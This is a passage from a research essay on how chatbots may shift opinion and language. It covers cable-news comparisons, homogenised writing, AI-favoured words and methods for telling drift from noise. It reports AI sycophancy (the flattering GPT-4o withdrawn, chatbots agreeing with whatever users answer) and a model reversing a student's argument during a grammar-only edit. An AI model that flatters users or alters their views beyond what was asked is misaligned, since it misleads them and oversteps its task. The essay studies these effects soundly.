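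An opposing source may take a long time to appear. The cable channel MSNBC had no obvious slant for its first ten years and began to turn liberal only around 2006. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that this altered the 2008 Republican vote by 0.09 points, a tiny fraction of their figure for Fox, because MSNBC had a smaller audience and was not far to the left of CNN. DellaVigna and Kaplan found a weaker Fox effect in towns with more cable channels. Competition may have weakened Fox's influence, or people with more channels may have watched less Fox.

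Martin and Yurukoglu also calculated how far cable channels could swing an election if their owners cared only about votes. The table shows the gap, in percentage points of the vote, between the best result the channels could produce for the Republicans and the best for the Democrats.

| Election | Fox News alone | CNN alone | One owner of Fox News, CNN and MSNBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
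| 2004 | 9.6 | 14.6 | 21.2 |
| 2008 | 15.7 | 18.6 | 28.9 |

These are worst cases, since a real owner also wants viewers, and Fox would have won the most viewers with a slant much closer to the centre than its actual one. A single owner of all three channels would have had far more power than any one channel, but less than the sum of the three channels' separate figures, because sources that agree partly duplicate each other's effects.

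AI models that share a slant would act somewhat like television channels with a single owner, even if their developers never coordinated. Their influence would cancel out only if rival models pushed in opposite directions, and the model families that Tsirtsis and colleagues audited mostly leaned the same way, with Grok a partial exception. Competition among a few AI companies therefore can't be relied on to balance public opinion, though their models may differ more if the companies start to compete for customers with different politics.

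People's choice of sources is another protection. In Martin and Yurukoglu's model, three more minutes of Fox a week in 2008 would have made a typical Democrat about 1 percentage point more likely to vote Republican, compared with 0.4 points for a typical Republican. But Democrats mostly avoided Fox. When the researchers removed people's taste for news they agreed with from the model, everyone watched a bit of everything, and the whole population moved to the right while the extremes shrank. With that taste restored, the average moved less, but viewers drifted into two camps.

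This protection is weaker for chatbots, because people mostly choose one for its writing or coding, or use the one that came with their phone or job. A Democrat who would never watch Fox may use a chatbot every day without considering its political slant. A slant shared by the popular chatbots would reach people across the political spectrum, as in the version of the model that leaves out political taste.

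The public may also push back against government policy. In 1995, the political scientist Christopher Wlezien proposed that the public behaves like a thermostat. When people say whether they want more or less spending on something, their answer reflects the gap between the level they prefer and the level they have:

demand for more = preferred level − current level.

As government spending rises towards what people want, their demand for more falls, and if spending rises past that point they start asking for less. Persuasion can still have a lasting effect, because it can change how much spending people want, much as someone can change the setting on a thermostat. Suppose people want spending of 60 and have 50, so their demand for more is 10. If chatbots persuade them to want 62, that demand rises to 12, and once the government spends 62, it falls to zero. If pollsters asked only whether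 people wanted more or less spending, opinion would appear to swing back, although the chatbots had permanently raised spending.

The thermostatic effect also occurs only with policies that people notice. If chatbots made people slightly more certain of their views or less willing to apologise, there would be no change in government spending for the public to react to. A rival campaign would be unlikely too, because parties and newspapers have reasons to dispute a claim about abortion but little reason to dispute an overconfident answer about medieval history. Opposing influences probably protect elections better than they protect everyday habits.

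### How far chatbots resemble a news channel

Chatbots share some of the features that made Fox effective. Many people return to the same source for years, and convenience strongly affects which one they use. A low channel number was enough to change what people watched, and most X users in the experiment had the default feed. A chatbot built into a phone has a similar advantage.

The amount of political contact is very different with chatbots. Someone who has eight chatbot conversations a week, 3.9 per cent of them political, would have about one political conversation every three weeks. If each lasted nine minutes, as in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, that would average just under three minutes a week. This is close to the extra Fox viewing that moved votes by 0.3 points. But most of those political conversations are practical requests, and the answers are probably much less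 slanted than Fox's programmes. The effect of direct chatbot conversations on voting should therefore be small for now, though not necessarily zero.

A television programme is also public. Opponents can record, quote and answer it, and viewers can learn its reputation from people who never watch. Chatbot conversations are private and differ from user to user, so a slant in them may escape the criticism a broadcaster would get. Privacy also makes the influence harder to pass on. The Facebook message worked only when people could see which friends had voted, and nobody sees which friends have changed their minds after talking to a chatbot.

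Chatbots can also answer a person's particular objections, which a news presenter can't do. This may be one reason why conversations have changed opinions more than advertisements have in experiments. But a chatbot that flatters both conservatives and socialists could influence each of them more than Fox did and still shift the country's average opinion less, because the two groups would move in opposite directions.

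Fox could change how its viewers voted, but chatbots also help with everyday tasks that Fox had no part in, such as drafting emails, marking essays and wording a difficult message to a sister. A slight bias in that help would reach people far more often than anything a chatbot tells them about an election.

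## Sameness in writing and speech

Everyday help with writing is also the one area where researchers have measured a change across a whole population. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some of the words it uses unusually often have become several times more common in scientific papers, and a few have become more common in conversation. Nobody planned this change, which seems to have come largely from many separate requests to draft or tidy up text.

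*Homogenisation* is a fall in the variety of what people across a population write, say or think. To detect it, researchers have to compare people's texts with each other, because a shared change in vocabulary doesn't necessarily make people more alike. If every writer starts using "underscore" twice as often, they may still differ from one another as much as before.

### Writing with help

Two experiments from 2024 found that writing with AI makes different people's texts more alike, as Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) recount in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* In one, Padmakumar and He had people write argumentative essays with a model trained to follow instructions, and the essays varied less from author to author. In the other, Doshi and Hauser offered writers story ideas from a model, and individual stories improved but resembled one another more.

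In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied the views people expressed as well as their wording. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, randomly assigning 45 to write alone and letting the other 55 use OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini however they liked. About half of the 55 used it lightly or not at all, and their essays looked much like those of people who wrote alone. The others had it write a large part of the text. Their essays were so similar in meaning that they formed a tight cluster, away from everything people had written alone. The share of these essays that took neither side was 69 per cent higher than among people without AI. The heavy users considered their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were just as satisfied with them.

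The experiment randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose whether to rely on it. People with no firm opinion about money may have been more willing to let the model write, in which case their essays would have been more neutral even without it. The questionnaires covered AI and creativity, not money, so the experiment can't show whether anyone's own opinion about money changed.

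A second test avoids the problem of self-selection. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays on self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues later gave the same drafts and comments to three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The students' own revisions were small and went in many directions. The models made larger changes, which mostly shifted the essays towards support for self-driving cars. This happened even when the models were told to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the perks of such cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed this, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The students never saw the models' versions, so nobody knows how many they would have rejected.

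The neutral essays on money seem to conflict with the study by Röttger and colleagues, in which readers found AI-assisted writers more extreme. The difference may arise because the models in that study started from a paragraph in which each person had already given an opinion. A model may exaggerate a position it is given and hedge when it has to come up with one.

In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested what models write when given only a question. They took 195 New York Times debates, containing 1,039 short essays by invited contributors, and put the same questions to five models from competing companies. Of the contributors' main arguments, 65 per cent had no close match in the same debate. When the researchers compared one typical argument from each model, only 3.4 per cent had no close match among the other models. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with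 cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene but giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Two of the nine human contributors made that argument, while others wrote about religious ritual or the history of advertising. On questions with two clear sides, 76 per cent of the human essays took a strong stance, compared with 63 per cent of the models' essays.

The newspaper probably invited contributors because they disagreed, so ordinary people's arguments might have varied less. But a user who wants ideas may get the common argument whichever model they choose. Asking for variety helps only partly. When the researchers told each model to make its answers as different as possible, a typical model still produced only about half of the distinct arguments that the human writers made. The models were most likely to miss arguments that only one person had made.

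### One assistant or two

People may become more alike even if AI only advises them. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, analysed short essays by 247 people who wrote alone, with one assistant, or with both Claude and ChatGPT. The assistants gave comments of at most 50 words on the writing. The average similarity between different people's ideas was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two, where 1 means identical.

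The increase with one assistant was small but statistically detectable, though such scores depend on how researchers extract and compare ideas. Using two assistants seemed to prevent this increase, but the difference between using one and two could have been due to chance. The two assistants also had different jobs. On argumentative essays, for example, one raised counterarguments while the other checked logic and evidence. Any benefit may therefore have come from the different instructions rather than from using two companies' models. People with two assistants also felt overwhelmed or confused more often.

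Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, worked out mathematically when a shared assistant reduces variety. In one version of their model, each writer has a preferred style but gives some weight, λ, to the assistant's style. Over time, the writer settles at

(1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × assistant's style.

Suppose one writer likes to use "however" 10 times in 10,000 words, another likes to use it 30 times, and the assistant uses it 40 times. If λ is 0.25, the writers end up at 17.5 and 32.5. Their average rises from 20 to 25, and the gap between them shrinks from 20 to 15.

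If the company keeps retraining the assistant on what the two writers produce, the assistant's rate gradually falls to 20, the average of their preferences. The writers then settle at 12.5 and 27.5. Their average is back to 20, but the gap is still 15. A study that only counted words would miss that the writers had permanently become more alike. Thejaswi and colleagues also show that assistants that adapt to each writer can preserve differences. Their work is purely theoretical and concerns style, not ideas. It also leaves out training on people's ratings, which could keep an assistant's style away from its users' average.

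### Excess words in print

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues looked for traces of AI in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They measured how much more often words appeared than expected from earlier years. If a word would normally appear in 1 per cent of abstracts but appears in 3 per cent, something has affected at least 2 per cent of them. By combining many words, they concluded that authors had used AI on at least 13.5 per cent of the abstracts from 2024. The figure reached 40 per cent in some groups of papers. These are minimums because AI can edit an abstract without adding any of the telltale words.

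The pandemic had also changed medical vocabulary, but mostly by adding words for new subjects, such as the drug name "remdesivir", whereas the later excess words were stylistic. Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT drives rise of ‘flowery language’ in journal abstracts* quotes a 2023 publication that promised insight by "meticulously delving into the intricate web" connecting two medical topics. AI use has probably grown since. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) cites newer work by Kobak titled *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*.

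Similar traces appear in other fields and among other writers. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million papers which estimated that AI had modified up to 22 per cent of the content in computer science by September 2024, and 9 per cent in mathematics. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) found "enhance" 14 times in the earlier set of student reports and 122 times in the later set.

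Models may overuse certain words because raters judge their responses one at a time during training. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites research suggesting that neither the models' design nor their training text explains the overuse, and that training on human feedback probably does. Raters may slightly prefer an answer with an elegant word, without considering what happens when millions of answers contain the same word.

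In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) suspect that something similar happened with the phrase "rather than". It appeared 0.13 times per 1,000 words in language technology papers from 2019 and 0.99 times in those from 2026. GPT-6 Sol used it about twice per 1,000 words when the researchers had it write papers from real titles and abstracts. In data that companies and academics use to train models, raters tended to prefer answers that contained the phrase. A contrast such as "a real effect rather than an artefact" may sound careful in one answer, but a rater who judges one answer at a time can't tell how tiresome the phrase becomes when it is repeated throughout a paper.

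The explanation is still uncertain. Zamaraeva and colleagues also examined an open model at successive stages of its training, and it used the phrase no more often after preference training than before. They suggest that the habit comes from large commercial companies' data and methods, which outsiders can't inspect.

### From the page to speech

Changes in print don't show that people have changed how they write, because models may have written some of the text. If people still used "rather than" at the 2019 rate and models used it twice per 1,000 words, the 2026 rate would result if models had written 46 per cent of the text. Speech is better evidence, because people rarely have a chatbot open while they talk.

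Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, transcribed 740,249 hours of speech from 360,445 academic talks on YouTube and 771,591 podcast episodes. To find the words ChatGPT uses more often than people do, they had it edit human texts and compared the versions before and after. They then matched each of these words with a group of words that ChatGPT uses about as often as people do, weighted so that the group's combined frequency followed the same trend as the word's before ChatGPT's release. They used any gap that opened after the release to estimate ChatGPT's effect.

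In the academic talks, the use of "delve" rose clearly above its comparison. Many of the 20 words that ChatGPT favours most became 25 to 50 per cent more common each year, while others barely changed and none clearly declined. Speakers may have been reading from scripts that ChatGPT helped to write, so the researchers also examined conversational podcasts. The use of "delve" rose detectably in podcasts about science and technology, business and education, but not in those about religion or sport. Exposure to AI-written text probably varies between these fields, which fits the idea that people pick up words from what they read.

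Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, chose 17 podcasts, mostly about science and technology, and listened to samples to check that the speech was unscripted. They compared 11 million words from before 2022 with a similar number from 2023 to 2025. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common and six less common, but only five of the increases and two of the decreases were statistically significant on their own. As a group, the AI-associated words rose by about 23 per cent, while a set of synonyms, such as "explore" for "delve", rose by 3 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

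The changes are small in absolute terms. "Delve" rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, or about one extra use in 80 hours of talk, and that increase could have been due to chance. Changes in the podcasts themselves may explain part of the overall rise. "Align" was among the five words with a detectable increase, but technology podcasts had also begun discussing how to align AI with human values. Lex Fridman's programme also grew from 21 to 31 per cent of the words.

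Yakura and colleagues think it plausible that the words have reached people who never used ChatGPT, which would be a spillover. The researchers can't confirm this because their recordings don't show which speakers had used it. They also suggest that AI's cultural traits may now be "irreversibly" part of human culture, though the later history of "delve" makes that doubtful.

### The fall of "delve"

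In March and April 2024, several papers listed words that ChatGPT overused. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) tracked such words in the abstracts of 1.3 million scientific papers posted online between 2018 and 2024. The use of "delve", "intricate" and other listed words began to decline almost immediately after the lists appeared. "Significant", which ChatGPT also overuses, kept becoming more common, while the use of "is" and "are", which it tends to edit out, continued to fall.

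Other researchers attributed the decline to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that use of the words started to fall in April, before the new model could have had an effect. They think authors still used AI but removed words that might reveal this. "Significant" is too ordinary to arouse suspicion, and fewer people had cited the paper that identified it. Later models may still have contributed to the decline, because developers can also read the lists of words associated with AI.

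Longer records support this account, though not completely. Kosch and colleagues examined all 14,262 papers published since 1982 by CHI, a large annual conference on how people use computers. "Delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then dropped to 0.06 in 2026. But "underscore" kept spreading even though it also appeared on lists of AI words, rising from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23 over the same years. Authors don't seem to be removing "rather than" either. Among 793 recent papers with at least two versions online, Zamaraeva and colleagues found the phrase slightly more often in the latest version than in the first.

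The least noticeable words may have changed the most consistently. Kosch and colleagues trained a simple program to tell apart CHI papers from 2021–2023 and 2024–2026 using only words like "of", "across" and "while", which have almost nothing to do with a paper's subject. Given one paper from each period, it would identify the later one 86 per cent of the time. For a similar split at 2014, the figure was 58 per cent, not much better than guessing.

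*When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) describes language models as changing which words people encounter, while people still choose which words they use. The decline of "delve" shows that these choices can reverse a change across a whole profession within two years. But people mostly correct what they notice, and they can't easily notice that "is" has become rarer. Slightly too much confidence or agreement in a chatbot's answers is probably also hard to notice, and so less likely to be corrected than "delve" was.

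### Whether scientific writing has become more alike

The word counts show a shift in vocabulary, but there is little sign so far that scientific writing has lost variety. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from five disciplines, published between 2015 and 2025. They tested 14,484 common words for a change in trend in 2022. After that year, 796 words became markedly more common, 199 became less common (including "good" and "happen"), and 71 rose and then fell, as "delve" did.

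Bekkerman and colleagues found changes in about 7 per cent of the common words they tested. They call the affected vocabulary negligible compared with the tens of millions of distinct words in the papers, but many of those words are presumably names, codes and errors.

Their other results are more reassuring. The variety of words within a paper did not change abruptly in 2022 in any discipline. Physics and mathematics papers stayed as varied in subject as before. Computer science papers had been growing more alike at a steady rate since well before ChatGPT, as the field concentrated on machine learning. Health and life science papers seemed to converge sharply after 2022, but most of this disappeared once the researchers removed standard phrases about licences and authors' contributions.

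At CHI, the vocabulary within papers became more varied, with one standard measure rising by 19 per cent between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026. The papers also became much harder to read, with longer words and denser sentences. AI may have accelerated this trend but did not start it. The trend began around 2021 or 2022, and the 2024 conference was the first whose authors could have used ChatGPT.

Papers can each have a rich vocabulary and still become more alike, if their authors all use the same words. Kosch and colleagues therefore also counted four-word phrases that appeared in more than one paper. The share of such phrases stayed between 0.37 and 0.41 per cent for a decade, exceeded that range every year from 2021 to 2025, and returned to 0.39 per cent in 2026. The rise began too early for ChatGPT to have caused it, and it ended when AI use was probably at its highest.

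Several things could explain why experiments find that AI makes texts more alike while these records mostly don't. Scientists write about their own results, which an assistant can't easily replace with a standard argument, and scientific papers followed fixed conventions long before AI. The effect may also be hard to see when only some people use AI. If a fifth of writers use the same assistant, both writers use it in only one pair out of 25. If only those pairs become more alike, by the 0.013 that Kumar and colleagues measured, average similarity across all pairs rises by about 0.0005, which most studies would miss. If everyone used the assistant, the rise would be 25 times as large.

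### From style to thought

The spread of words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "underscore", shows that small influences can change a whole population's language without any plan or coordination. The effects of separate conversations did not cancel out, because the models repeatedly pushed everyone towards the same words.

However, vocabulary is unusually easy to change, because few people care about a word like "underscore" as much as they care about abortion or taxes. Writers can also adopt a word without deciding to, by leaving an AI's sentence unedited. None of the word-frequency studies measured beliefs or values, so their results could reflect a change in writers' thinking or only their acceptance of some edits.

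Yakura and colleagues point out that language affects thought, and suggest that people who pick up the words models prefer may also pick up ways of thinking that come with them. They can't test this with their data. The experiments give it some support, since a single assistant made people's ideas slightly more alike, and biased writing assistants have shifted people's attitudes. But those experiments measured people during or just after writing, and nobody has followed writers for years to see whether their ideas converge when they write without an assistant.

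AI-written text can also affect an institution even when nobody's thinking has changed. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference, relies on researchers to review submitted papers. It banned AI-written reviews for 2026, but detection software classified about 21 per cent of the 75,000 reviews as written by AI. Abdulhai and colleagues selected some 9,000 papers that had one human-written review and one AI-written review. The AI reviews gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 compared with 4.13. They were more than twice as likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the work, and less likely to comment on the paper's clarity.

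If authors learn what reviewers reward, researchers in a field could come to care more about reproducibility and less about clarity, even though no reviewer had changed their mind about either. That might be an improvement. People still decide which papers the conference accepts, and Abdulhai and colleagues did not test whether the AI reviews altered those decisions.

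## How to tell drift from noise

Researchers could trace the rise of "delve" because they had millions of documents and could count the word in each. Nobody has a comparable record of what people think about taxes or how confident they feel. Researchers mostly rely on surveys for that, and a survey's average moves a little each time simply because different people answer.

### Detecting a one-point change

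Suppose half of a country supports a policy and chatbots raise that to 51 per cent. The number of people that pollsters need in each of two surveys is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the levels of support before and after. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change. Here n is about 39,000. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people can reliably detect only a change of about six points.

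Interviewing the same people twice takes a smaller sample, about 7,800 people if their two answers correlate at 0.8. But a larger sample can't correct for a change in who responds. If 5.2 per cent of supporters and 5 per cent of opponents answer a pollster's call, support will come out at 51 per cent in an evenly split country.

Waiting makes a steady drift easier to detect. If support rises by a point a year, two surveys of about 1,600 people each, taken five years apart, will probably show it. But far more will have happened in those years that could explain the rise. Even a few weeks can contain several major events. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, three weeks after the American midterm elections and three weeks before a congressional committee recommended prosecuting Donald Trump.

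Comparing people who use chatbots with people who don't is little help, because the two groups differ in age, education and work, and their opinions might have moved apart anyway. The non-users also read messages, articles and posts that AI helped to write, so they don't show how opinions would have changed without AI.

### What experiments on individuals miss

Random assignment solves this problem for individuals, but each person who gets the chatbot still lives among others who didn't. Suppose the chatbot moves its users' own views by 0.10 SD, and everyone's final opinion is half their own view and half the average opinion around them. If a whole town uses the chatbot, the town's average opinion moves by 0.10 SD.

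Suppose researchers give the chatbot to a random half of the town. Users end up 0.075 SD from where they started, and non-users end up 0.025 SD from where they started because users influence them. The difference between the groups is 0.05 SD, half the effect of universal use. If the researchers instead give it to one person in a thousand, non-users barely move, but users also move less because their friends haven't changed, and the difference is again 0.05 SD.

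A larger experiment of this kind would only measure the 0.05 more precisely. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues had a standard error of about 0.018 SD. Quadrupling its size would have halved that, but still wouldn't have shown what happens when everyone's friends use the same chatbot. Norms are even harder to study this way. If people change a habit only after a quarter of their colleagues have, an experiment that reaches one colleague in a thousand will find no effect.

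Individual experiments can also overstate the effect of universal use. A slanted chatbot with a hundred million users might provoke newspaper investigations and rival products that weaken its influence, but one tested on 3,000 paid participants won't.

Researchers can measure some of the missing influence if they know who talks to whom, as they did in the Facebook voting experiments. They can also put the AI inside the group. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) compared people in an experiment who had an AI bot among their peers with people who did not. Those with the bot were less likely to say their views had stayed the same, and more likely to say their peers' ratings and reasons had influenced them. This method captures influence that comes through a group, but a network built for an experiment has no norms of its own to change.

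### Randomising whole communities

The most direct solution is to give whole communities different versions of a model and compare the communities' averages. The comparison then includes the influence neighbours have on each other.

This kind of study needs many communities, because communities differ for reasons unrelated to the version they get, and each counts as little more than one observation. Suppose 2 per cent of the variation in attitudes lies between communities, and researchers survey 500 people in each. To detect a shift of 0.034 SD, they would need about 300 communities with each version, or 300,000 interviews in all. If an earlier survey predicted each community's later average very well (a correlation of 0.9), they would need fewer than 60 with each version. To detect a shift of 0.2 SD, they would need about ten with each version, even without the earlier survey.

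Communities also have to be fairly self-contained, but people talk to friends in other towns every day. Schools and workplaces that buy a chatbot for everyone may be the most practical choice, though their members go home to families that use other chatbots.

### Staggered rollouts

Companies often release a product in some places before others. Like the uneven spread of Fox News, this lets researchers make a similar comparison without running an experiment. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, studied a tool on the petition site Change.org that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access in October 2023, eleven weeks before users in Australia.

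The researchers used a method called *difference-in-differences*. They measured how petitions changed in the three countries with the tool and subtracted the change in Australia over the same period. This assumes that petitions in all four countries would otherwise have changed in parallel, as they had before the launch. The tool added about 54 words to the median petition, which had been 110 words long, and raised the average similarity between petitions by 23 per cent. It did not help petitions attract signatures or comments.

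Because the study covered all petitions on the site, it would also pick up indirect effects, such as people imitating AI-written petitions they had read. The researchers compared petitions by whether their writers had access to the tool, whether or not they used it, so they did not have to guess which petitions AI had written. They also looked at 4,611 people who wrote more than one petition. Those who gained access between their first and second petitions wrote 39 per cent more the second time, compared with 6 per cent more for those who had no access either time. The change therefore didn't come only from new kinds of people joining the site.

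Such a design depends on very few places, so anything peculiar to Australia in late 2023 could look like an effect of the tool. Australia held a national referendum less than two weeks into the period, for example. The results were similar, though, when the researchers added New Zealand and India to the comparison. Eleven weeks is also a short time for beliefs to change, and the comparison ended once Australians had the tool too.

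### Bans and outages

Removing a chatbot can be as informative as introducing one. Italy banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 over data privacy, and OpenAI blocked users there for about four weeks. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared software developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal before, during and after the ban. The comparison tests an effect twice, because an outcome that fell when access ended should recover when access returned. An unrelated event is unlikely to start and stop on the same two dates.

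However, bans are rarely complete. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that output in Italy fell sharply but only briefly, and concluded that users had found ways around the block. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) points out that the ban did not affect GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology. A study of the ban therefore probably understates the effect of losing AI altogether.

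Outages are shorter but much more frequent. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry that includes 709 disruptions lasting one to 24 hours at companies that make large AI models. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of traders releasing new automated trading programs on the Ethereum blockchain fell by about a third. Programs already running kept trading, and the same people's releases of other new software on the blockchain did not change. This makes the AI outage a much more convincing explanation, because a public holiday or a fault in the blockchain would probably have disrupted those activities too.

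Outages show what people need AI for today, but they are a poor guide to how AI has changed people. If half of a shift in opinion fades in a month, an eight-hour outage removes less than 1 per cent of the shift, which is far too little to detect. Even the Italian ban would have removed only about half. Wu cites research on customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months and kept their faster pace when it went down. An outage study would find no effect on those agents because the effect had lasted. Turning off X's feed algorithm was misleading for the same reason, since its effect also persisted.

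### Updates that reverse a bias

A model update changes the AI's influence while people keep using the product. If auditors find that a new version no longer overstates its certainty about a claim, users' confidence in that claim should begin to fall if the model had been inflating it. The evidence would be stronger if a series of updates pushed a bias one way and then the other and users' beliefs followed, since no ordinary social trend would change direction on the same dates.

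The effects of an update are hard to measure because companies usually update everyone at once, which leaves nobody to compare with, and change many features together. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, too soon for most surveys to measure any effect. Companies could make these effects far easier to measure by releasing updates first in randomly chosen regions and publishing the dates.

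### A break that was mostly comment length

A good comparison is useless if the measure is faulty. In August 2026 Fengming Liu posted a paper reporting that conservatives on the discussion site Reddit had begun to write more alike after ChatGPT's release, while progressives had not. The paper covered 6 million comments written between 2019 and 2025 in two forums, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal, and the result held up under several statistical methods. In November Liu replaced the paper with a reanalysis that withdrew the claim. Liu and Shu (2026) give the fullest account of the error in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*.

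The original study used a language model called DeBERTa to turn each comment into an *embedding*, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning. It then averaged the similarity between pairs of comments in each month, where 1 means identical. But DeBERTa gives even unrelated comments an average similarity of 0.92, and longer comments score higher. When Liu and Shu cut 20,000 long comments to various lengths, their similarity rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150, a difference eight times as large as the reported break.

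Conservatives' comments in r/AskConservatives shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stabilised in length. Similarity fell while the comments were shrinking, as if people were writing in more varied ways, and levelled off once their length did. Because the statistical model projected the earlier decline in similarity forward, it treated the levelling off as a sudden shift towards more similar writing, at about the time ChatGPT appeared.

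To find out how much of the result came from comment length, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length from any group or month. This *placebo* data kept the changes in length but removed everything else, including what people had said and when. The gap between conservatives and progressives was 0.0089 in the real comments and averaged 0.0072 in fifty placebo versions, so length alone reproduced 81 per cent of the gap.

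The test for a break also gave too many false positives. In simulated data where nothing changed, not even the length of comments, 10 to 15 per cent of runs showed a statistically significant break, when only 5 per cent should have. A researcher who applied such a test to five unrelated outcomes would have a roughly even chance of finding at least one break that wasn't there.

In the first version of the paper, Liu tried 2,377 dates as the supposed turning point, and the shift at ChatGPT's release was almost exactly in the middle of the range of results. He took this as a reason to doubt the date but kept the finding. In *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact*, Liu (2026) now argues that this comparison should be the main test. He had also built an index of people's growing exposure to AI from the release dates of seven models. When he assigned the releases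 to random months, 22 per cent of the resulting indices fitted the corrected data at least as well as the original.

For the reanalysis, Liu compared only comments of similar length and used a model designed to measure similarity. The conservative shift fell from 0.96 to 0.13, in units of each measure's month-to-month variation before ChatGPT. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.21 to 0.48, so an effect as large as the original one is unlikely. The reanalysis can't rule out a difference between conservatives and progressives, because it could reliably detect only a gap of 3.5 or more in the same units.

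One change did turn out to be real. Comments from the left and the right grew more alike between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed. A study that compared only 2019 with 2025 could easily have attributed this change to AI.

Longer texts can cause the same fault. On two technical question-and-answer sites, answers grew longer after ChatGPT's release and scored as more alike on the DeBERTa measure. The placebo reproduced the entire rise in similarity. AI may have caused the extra length, which would be a real effect on writing but not evidence that people's ideas had converged.

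Liu and Shu reviewed 31 studies that used this kind of measure and rated ten as having at least a medium risk of the same problem. One was the Change.org study, because the petitions had become 49 per cent longer. Its finding may well survive, since Corpus and colleagues used a different model, which gave petitions an average similarity of only 0.24 before the tool arrived. They also estimate that AI wrote more than half of the petitions once people had access, and some similarity is likely when all of those came from the same model and instructions. A length placebo would show how much of the 23 per cent remains.

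### Political slant on Reddit

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, reported a different change after ChatGPT's release. They collected 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum and scored each from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). The scores depended on phrases that Democrats or Republicans in Congress use more often, such as "gun violence" or "gas prices". They classified users as liberal or conservative by their average score between June and November 2021. Then they compared how each group's comments changed after 30 November 2022 with how they had changed after the same date in 2021.

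By this comparison, ChatGPT made liberals' comments 0.0030 points more liberal and conservatives' comments 0.0026 points more conservative. These figures are tiny because most comments contain no partisan phrases, but the researchers calculate that a shift this size would move a typical comment into the most extreme 30 per cent on its side. Comments also became slightly less hostile. The researchers attribute this pattern to sycophancy, suggesting that chatbots helped people write polite replies that agreed with whatever they were answering.

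The researchers checked the result using three false launch dates, set one year, six months and three weeks before the real one. None showed polarisation, which they take as evidence that no earlier trend or event explains their finding. But a false date should produce almost no effect, and two of the three produced large effects in the opposite direction. With the date a year early, liberals appeared to become 0.0033 points more conservative and conservatives 0.0030 points more liberal. Because the method finds shifts of this size when no product was launched, it provides only weak evidence for the shift of 0.0030 at the real launch.

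The study's own estimates suggest what went wrong. In the table, a plus sign means a move in the conservative direction.

| Authors | Change after 30 November 2021 | Change after 30 November 2022 | Difference credited to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| Conservative | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |

Neither group's slant moved much after ChatGPT appeared. Nearly all of the supposed effect comes from the year before, when both groups moved towards the centre.

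Regression to the mean could have caused that earlier movement. Someone who happened to use a few more liberal phrases than usual in the autumn of 2021 would be classified as a liberal, and the same comments would serve as the "before" measurement. By winter, the person's average would probably have returned to its usual level. A year later, the chance excess was already gone, so its disappearance could not cause any further movement.

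This explanation also fits the test with the date set six months early. In that test's comparison year, the dividing line fell just before the period used to classify authors, and liberals' comments appeared to become more liberal as soon as that period began. Regression to the mean should also be strongest among people who comment rarely, because their averages depend on few comments. The reported effect was almost four times as large among less active liberals as among active ones, which Wang and colleagues attribute to less active users' greater reliance on ChatGPT. They could test for regression to the mean by classifying authors only on comments from before September 2021, when the first comparison period began.

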